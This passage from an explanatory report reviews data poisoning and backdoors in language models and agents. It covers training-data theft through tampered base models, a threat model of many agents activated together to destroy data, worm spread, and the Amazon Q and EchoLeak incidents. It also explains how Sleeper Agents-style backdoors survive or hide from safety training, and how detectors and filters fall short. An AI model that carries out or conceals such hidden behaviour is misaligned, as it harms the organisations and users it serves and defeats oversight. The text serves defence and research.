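This attack also undermines differential privacy, a common privacy protection that adds random noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. Developers often add less noise than the theory recommends for strong protection, assuming that the theoretical worst case never happens in practice. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered base model can cause nearly the worst case, so adding less noise is unsafe if the base model comes from an untrustworthy source.

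*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later extended the theft to the kind of model behind chatbots, using training instead of editing weights by hand. Before releasing the model, its maker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. A company then fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers and offers it to the public. When the maker gives it the secret instruction, the model repeats the company's questions instead of the original ones.

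The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3% of the questions word for word. If they already knew the first word of every question, this rose to 94.9%. Larger models leaked more. Models without the backdoor also leaked questions, but far fewer. In one comparison, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of the questions from an ordinary model and 39.6% from a backdoored one.

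The attack works because several popular training programs train the model to predict the user's questions as well as the answers, so the model memorises both. A company that trained only on the answers would probably leak far fewer questions. A company that limits or monitors usage might also notice the theft, because the researchers drew 2,000 responses for each likely first word, and trying 50 words at that rate takes 100,000 requests.

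A law firm that fine-tuned a model on its clients' questions could expose those clients even if nobody broke into its computers. Private data does get into training sets. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites a privacy regulator's inspection that found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

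That paper describes a variant in which the attacker tampers with the code that comes with a model. When a company trains the model on its own machines, the code makes the model memorise secrets such as passwords, which the attacker later extracts by asking the model questions. Training on a private computer therefore gives less protection than many companies assume.

*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) describes an attack on federated fine-tuning. In this method, several organisations jointly improve a model without sharing their data with one another. A tampered adapter records each organisation's training examples so that the attacker can reconstruct them afterwards. Hospitals are obvious candidates for federated fine-tuning, and they would rely on the privacy that this attack removes.

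People who only use a finished model can be victims too. Companies save money by processing several users' requests together in one batch. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler and Petrov, 2025) shows that someone who alters the model's structure can read the requests and answers of other users in the same batch and change what those users receive.

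In all of these cases the attacker supplies the model or its code, so they are not data poisoning in the strict sense. No one has shown that an attacker could make someone else's base model capture private data by planting pages on the web.

### What must coincide for large-scale damage

A backdoor that steals one user's details is a local problem. Matsuoka analyses a much worse case, named "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army of clone soldiers against its own commanders. Many trusted agents contain the same hidden rule, and a common signal makes them all destroy whatever they can reach. For this to happen, six conditions must hold together:

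$$
C = I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U
$$

- $I$: a hidden malicious rule is present.
- $D$: the rule survives until the attacker needs it.
- $T$: something activates it.
- $A$: the agent has the authority to take a damaging action.
- $W$: valuable targets are within reach of that authority.
- $U$: the organisation can't contain the damage or recover from it.

The attack must also reach many agents. A popular model could carry the rule to all of them in advance, as it would if its pretraining data were poisoned. An attacker could instead write the rule into a memory that the agents share. In either case, a widely read email or web page could then activate the rule. The attack could also spread as a worm, with infected agents passing the rule to others in their messages.

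The harm a hidden rule can do depends greatly on where the model runs. The table summarizes Matsuoka's comparison of four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Likely result if the rule activates |
|---|---|
| Chat model with no tools or network access | Misleading text, or a leak if the user passes the text on |
| Agent in a disposable workspace with no outside connection | Loss of the workspace until someone restores it |
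| Many connected agents with shared memory, shared logins and broad permissions | Destruction across the organisation, with restored machines becoming infected again |
| Connected agents with narrow permissions, checked software and protected backups | An isolated failure |

A company whose agents can delete files on its main servers and alter its backups may lose all its data if a backdoor in the agents' model activates. If the backups were on a disconnected system that no agent could reach, the same attack through the same model would destroy only some days of work.

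Matsuoka also works through an example of how a worm might spread between two kinds of agent. Let $a$ be the average number of new infections that an agent of the first kind causes among its own kind, $d$ the same for the second kind, and $b$ and $c$ the numbers that each kind causes in the other. If $a$ and $d$ are both below 1, neither kind could sustain an outbreak alone. The worm still grows if:

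$$
bc > (1-a)(1-d)
$$

With $a = 0.75$, $b = 0.40$, $c = 0.55$ and $d = 0.45$, the left side is 0.22 and the right side about 0.14, so the worm spreads. These numbers are invented, and no one has measured them for real agents. Still, the example shows that a company could test each type of agent separately, find both safe, and have an outbreak when it connects them.

All six conditions must be true together, but they don't indicate how likely that is. Separate experiments have demonstrated most of the individual steps, but each used its own model, tools and assumptions, so multiplying their success rates would not give a meaningful probability.

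### Whether any of this has happened

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no documented case of the complete scenario, and no released model in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights. Private incidents could have gone unreported, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered would not have caused an incident. The experiments by Hu and colleagues and in *SilentCall* came out after the review, but they are laboratory demonstrations, so they do not change its conclusion.

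Parts of the scenario have occurred without any poisoned training data. In July 2025, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to modify an official release of Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q. The attacker added an instruction for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. A syntax error, rather than a permission check, stopped the instruction from running.

Four months later, a worm called Shai-Hulud 2.0 infected 796 packages of shared program code with a combined total of more than 20 million downloads a week. It stole login details and was programmed to destroy the user's files if it could neither spread nor send anything out. It was conventional malware and needed no AI model to spread. In another attack, in August 2025, malware on programmers' computers tried to use the AI coding agents already installed there to search for sensitive files. This attack relied on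 the agents' existing access to the files, not on a backdoor in the agents.

An assistant can also leak data without having been poisoned. Security researchers found that a single malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot retrieve an organisation's confidential data and send it out, a flaw known as EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it and reported no known attacks on customers. Anyone who can send an email can try this kind of attack, called prompt injection, whereas the backdoor in the study by Hu and colleagues needed about half a million planted documents to work well. An investigator who finds that an agent has leaked data or run a strange command should therefore check its recent inputs and the software around it before suspecting its training.

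## Detecting poisoned data and limiting the damage

Deleting a poisoned document before training costs almost nothing, while retraining a finished model can cost millions. But early removal requires finding a few bad documents among hundreds of millions, whereas a later defence only has to stop a bad answer or command. This section covers the defences in the order that poisoned data reaches them.

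### Records of where data and models came from

A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, when it was collected and how it has changed since. OWASP recommends keeping these records as a "bill of materials" and using version control to log every change to a dataset. If an employee altered a hospital's case notes before fine-tuning, such a log could reveal the change and let the hospital restore the original. Records are therefore most useful against insiders and dishonest suppliers.

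Checksums, the hashes described earlier, reveal whether a file has changed. A digital signature also shows who signed it. If EleutherAI signed its model files, a user who checked the signature would notice that PoisonGPT was not the genuine model, because the forgers could not sign it with EleutherAI's private key. But a signature proves only that the file has not changed since it was signed. If a developer unknowingly trained a model on poisoned pages and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

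Graf and colleagues suggest three partial defenses against comments planted in pages crawled from the open web, which lack a trusted original. Developers could strip out comments or filter them separately from the main page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of a page to find text that users added between crawls. All three would also affect honest comments, and none would stop an attacker who publishes on their own site.

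Blocking known propaganda sites, as TildeOpen's developers did, helps against false information. But it misses copies on other sites, which is where Waight and colleagues found most of the Chinese state-media text.

### What filters remove

Filtering should help most against open abuse and crude spam, because these look different from good text. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on text that reads normally but is wrong. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, the protest project that feeds false material to crawlers. Human checkers found fabricated facts, misused programming functions or broken logic in 68% of a sample of 322 responses.

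The researchers then ran the material through public copies of the filters used to build well-known training datasets. The code filters kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. About two-thirds of the code was defective both before and after filtering. The filters check whether code is well formed, not whether it works, and nearly all of this code was well formed.

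Results for prose depended on the dataset whose filters the researchers used. The table shows how much of each kind of text survived.

| Text | FineWeb filters | C4 filters | DCLM filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages in many languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already accepted into FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

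The filters removed much of the poisoned prose because of its style rather than because it was poisoned. Most of it resembled technical documentation, and one rule rejects pages on which too many "words" contain no letters. That rule removed genuine documentation even more often, and an attacker would avoid it by writing in an ordinary style. In a test on pages from a crawler trap, a small change in punctuation raised the share that passed the filters from 16.4% to 91.9%.

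Language models did not check the facts reliably. When six models judged which documents were defective, their agreement with the human checkers ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another was 0.92.

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, works against attackers who copy and paste. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 179 copies of pages from one blogger's crawler trap in Common Crawl, of which only 55 were distinct. The same step would remove 16 of 525 pages from two other tools, because those tools generate new text for each request or address. For the same reason, a developer who identifies one Poison Fountain page cannot use its fingerprint to find the others.

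Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from Poison Fountain's own feed in the first half of 2026. That is far fewer than 250, and the documents have no common rule for a model to learn. More of the project's documents may have reached the archive through other websites that the researchers did not trace.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to examine more closely, but filters miss poison in them too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 harmless ones. Most filters found none of the poison. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, compared with 0.857 for the medical knowledge-graph check described earlier. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary answers on the right subject, so they contained little unusual text for a filter to detect.

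In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that a check for unusual word frequencies and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset with a rare trigger word. They each caught less than 6% of the examples in a subtler attack, which passed on a fondness for a person, country or religion through answers that seemed unrelated to it. Telling the judge exactly how the attack worked made little difference. However, nearly all the tests used datasets containing only poisoned examples, and the attack weakened as the poisoned share fell, so an attacker would need to supply much of the dataset.

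A newer filter for captioned images, *TraceGuard* (2026), looks for groups of examples that share a pattern and could jointly influence training. It works without an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. It suppressed a range of attacks in 19 test configurations and kept much more clean data than some rival methods. It still removes examples from unpoisoned datasets, and attackers who adapt to it remain a problem.

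### Finding 250 documents among 260 million

Suppose a developer wants to find the 250 poisoned documents in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues, which used 260 billion tokens of training text. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the dataset contains about 260 million of them. A filter that wrongly flags just 0.1% of innocent documents would flag:

$$
0.001 \times 260{,}000{,}000 = 260{,}000
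$$

Even if the filter also caught every poisoned document, the share of flagged documents that were really poisoned would be:

$$
\frac{250}{250 + 260{,}000} \approx 0.1\%
$$

A reviewer would have to read about 1,000 innocent documents for each poisoned one. At a minute each, checking every flagged document would take more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work. With 15 trillion tokens of training text, the filter would raise 15 million false alarms, and the review would take more than a century. The filter's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flagged documents to be poisoned.

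The developer could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. Losing 0.1% of the training data would hardly matter. The harder problem is then the poison that the filter misses. If it catches a share $r$ of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must submit:

$$
N = \frac{250}{1 - r}
$$

If a filter removes $r = 90\%$ of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 2,500 of them, and at $r = 99\%$ the attacker needs 25,000. Getting one poisoned document into a dataset through comments takes about 750 attempts, so 25,000 documents would take almost 19 million comments. A good filter can therefore make an attack take much more work without stopping it. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all the poison, which is true when adding documents takes the attacker little effort.

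Real filters also raise more false alarms than this example assumes. The two filters that Draganov and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of examples in clean fine-tuning data. At the higher rate, the developer would delete about 20 million clean documents. These deletions could be concentrated in particular kinds of writing, as they were in technical documentation.

Developers of open datasets publish their filters, so an attacker can test a document against them and revise it until it passes. Graf and colleagues also expect languages with little text online to be more vulnerable to poisoning.

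### Whether later training removes a backdoor

OWASP advises developers to monitor training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. A sudden jump could reveal a large amount of corrupted text, but monitoring loss is unlikely to detect 250 poisoned documents among 260 million. It is also unlikely to show whether the model has learned a backdoor, since in *SilentCall*, runs with almost identical training scores produced backdoors of very different strength.

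*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, led by the AI company Anthropic, challenged the common assumption that safety training would remove hidden behaviour. The researchers trained models to have one of two backdoors. One made the model repeat a hostile sentence when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in public use. The other made it write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

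The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. The backdoors often survived all three, especially in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make the problem worse. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the result by saying that such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better. The model then misbehaves less often on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, so it appears to testers to have improved while the backdoor remains.

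The study showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it could not show how often a backdoor from a real attack would survive. The researchers fully controlled the fine-tuning that installed the backdoors, and someone planting web pages does not have that control.

Later experiments on whether post-training removes pretraining poison had mixed results. The command backdoor planted by Hu and colleagues survived clean post-training, most strongly in the largest model. Graf and colleagues planted brand preferences, and these weakened more in the largest models. After supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

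The difference may arise because ordinary training conversations often compare and recommend things, which can overwrite a preference, but almost never contain the trigger for a command backdoor. If so, clean post-training would be a better defence against planted opinions than against hidden triggers. However, the studies used different models and measures, and nobody has tested the two kinds of poison side by side.

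Further training on clean text also weakens backdoors, but at an unpredictable speed. Souly and colleagues took several models with an almost perfect language-switching backdoor and trained them further on clean text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so early measurements would have misled a developer about which would last.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports similarly mixed results for agents that use tools. Later fine-tuning erased some backdoors, weakened others and left others intact, and in some cases rerouted the behaviour instead of removing it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) adds that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives. Clean post-training might therefore help, but developers should test for backdoors afterwards.

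### Scanning a finished model

Ordinary benchmarks rarely contain the trigger, and there are too many possible triggers to test them all. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible five-token strings. Testing a million per second would take about a billion years.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search by exploiting the fact that models often memorise the examples that gave them a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical tool for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

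The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 pieces of text that the model produces in response. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger. The software then looks for strings that recur in this text and adds each one to ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to have three effects:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
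- Its output becomes more predictable.
- Its output differs sharply from what it would otherwise have written.

The scanner picks the ten strings that best match this pattern and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner does not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger did so about half the time.

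Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and five of six whose backdoor produced insecure code. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, its detection rate was 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. In the cases it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the collected text or did not rank in the top ten.

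The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. Even a rate of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms in a scan of a million clean models.

The scanner is designed for triggers that are fixed strings, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say their study does not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. The code-style trigger described earlier, for example, has no particular string to recover. The scanner also tests for only two kinds of payload, so it would need a new test to detect a backdoor that quietly recommended a bad product. It requires the model's files, which outsiders do not have for most commercial chatbots, and it cannot remove a backdoor it finds.

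*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's main assumption on a trigger based on meaning. The backdoor responded to prompts that showed an obsession with a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the series, and that one would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the sampling step and prompted the model somewhat differently, but it suggests that memorised text may reveal little when there is no fixed phrase to memorise.

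Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the investigator already knows what the backdoor does. They then tried to identify the situation that triggers it from the model's internal activity. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Another approach looks for the trigger in the model's weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the weights of two small fine-tuned models to score every token in the vocabulary. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, far better than chance. The method failed when the attacker trained the model to defeat it, but traces of the trigger remained in the weights, so a better method may find them.

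Researchers can also look for signs that a backdoor is active. Matsuoka cites simple detectors that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to tell triggered prompts from normal ones. They score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%, and could warn a company when an attack happens. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods usually assume some knowledge of the backdoor, which a real defender would not have.

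Detecting a trigger is easier than disabling it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language. Features in another part of the network controlled it. Removing the features that best detect a trigger might therefore leave the backdoor working and make it harder to detect.

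Questioning a model can expose a planted opinion. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models about their favourite things, an AI judge flagged a problem in every case, but it also did so in 30% of cases for a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the opinion appeared only after a trigger.

### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

Matsuoka argues that even perfect scanning is not enough, because a clean model may later pick up a hidden rule from its memory, a retrieved document or a plug-in. The most reliable controls are therefore outside the model, where a poisoned model cannot switch them off.

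Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its job requires. This limits the ways a backdoor can leak data, run commands or help an intruder log in. An agent that summarises letters, for example, does not need permission to delete them. To prevent thefts like the one Zhang and Pei demonstrated, a company could let one agent read private notes and another use the web, and control what passes between them.

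Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's actions more practical than relying on clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent must issue a command, and another program can inspect that command before it runs. A program that allowed downloads only from approved addresses would have blocked their payload, even if nobody knew the backdoor existed. Such checks matter most for triggers such as ordinary file paths, which a company cannot remove from its employees' requests without making the agent useless.

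The program can ask a person to approve commands that could have serious consequences. This works only if the person can tell a bad request from a good one. Someone who sees dozens of installation requests a day may approve a malicious one, particularly if downloading a program is a normal step in the task. The approval screen should show the actual command and address, because a poisoned agent could describe them misleadingly.

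None of this stops a chatbot from giving false medical advice or insulting someone, because in those cases the answer itself does the damage. A company can check answers before users see them, but it may then block many true ones, which was the weakness of the medical check described earlier.

Source labels can help readers spot false information that an assistant has retrieved. A label should name the publisher and show whether it is a state outlet or a company selling the product in question. In the bixonimania case, a note that the only source was an unreviewed preprint would have given readers a reason to doubt that the disease was real. Labels do little for people who don't read them. They also cannot name the source of a claim the model learned in training, though an assistant could mark such a claim as unsourced.

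### Undoing the damage

If a developer discovers poisoned data after release, the quickest remedy is to go back to an earlier version of the model. This works well when the poison was in a recent fine-tuning dataset, but fails if it was spread throughout pretraining, because every saved version after the first few may have been trained on some of it.

Retraining without the poison is more thorough, but the developer first has to find the poisoned documents. Provenance records from before training can help with this. If a site's text changes with every request, the copies have no common fingerprint, but the developer can still use the recorded web address to find everything collected from that site. Without such records, the developer might retrain at great expense on data that still contains the poison.

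Training the model against the particular behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with their language-switching backdoor, takes fewer resources, but the developer has to know what the payload is. The developer should also test many variations of the trigger afterwards, since *Sleeper Agents* showed that a model can learn to hide a backdoor better.

Replacing an agent's model may not be enough. Matsuoka points out that a new model can read the same malicious instruction from old memory, and that a harmful plug-in will survive the change. An organisation also needs clean copies of the agent's memory, settings and tools, and backups that no agent can alter. Isolating agents from one another slows an outbreak. In Matsuoka's invented example of a worm spreading between two kinds of agent, isolation and limits on stored instructions cut the worm's growth factor from 1.092 to 0.381. An outbreak dies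 out on average when this factor is below 1.

### Where OWASP's advice is weak

OWASP's 2025 entry lists ten ways to prevent poisoning. Several are sensible, such as tracking where data came from and checking suppliers. But the list is unranked and does not show which of the five scenarios each one addresses or include evidence that they work. A small company could spend its whole budget on anomaly detection, which often fails, before restricting what its agent can do. OWASP covers excessive permissions in a separate entry, although an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can cause if it is backdoored.

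Retrieving documents when the model answers is one recommended way to reduce the risk of invented facts. It can correct false information learned in training if the retrieved documents are reliable. But it also gives attackers a faster way to plant false information than poisoning the training data, as the hot-dog hoax and the fake Apollo-9 wristband showed. Retrieval would be safer from a controlled collection, with limits on who can add documents.

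Another suggestion is to store information from users in such a database, so that a company can change it without retraining the model. This makes false entries easy to delete. But text planted by one user could then affect answers to others, unless the company keeps users' records separate.

OWASP also recommends testing a model with "adversarial techniques, such as federated learning", but federated learning is a way to train a model jointly, not a way to test one. It can make poisoning harder to notice because nobody can inspect all the training data.

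### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it last revised in March 2025. It sorts poisoning mainly by the attacker's aim, such as making a system worse in general, changing its output for chosen inputs or planting a backdoor. It also describes possible defences and their limits. The taxonomy is voluntary, but it gives researchers and companies a common vocabulary, and Matsuoka uses its terms.

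In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more practical guidance, *AI Data Security*. It advises organisations to choose reliable sources, record where data came from, verify it with hashes and digital signatures, and control who can change it. It specifically warns about the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated, which use lapsed domains and timed edits.

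These measures suit a bank's fine-tuning dataset better than a crawl of the whole web, where a hash can confirm only that a false page has not changed since someone collected it. The guidance also asks model developers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a developer who never checked for poisoning could truthfully sign that statement.

The European Union's AI Act goes further because it is binding. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. These systems include ones that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The Act leaves developers and the bodies that write technical standards to decide which measures are good enough.

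The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Even then, an ordinary chatbot that recommends a fake wristband would usually fall outside Article 15.
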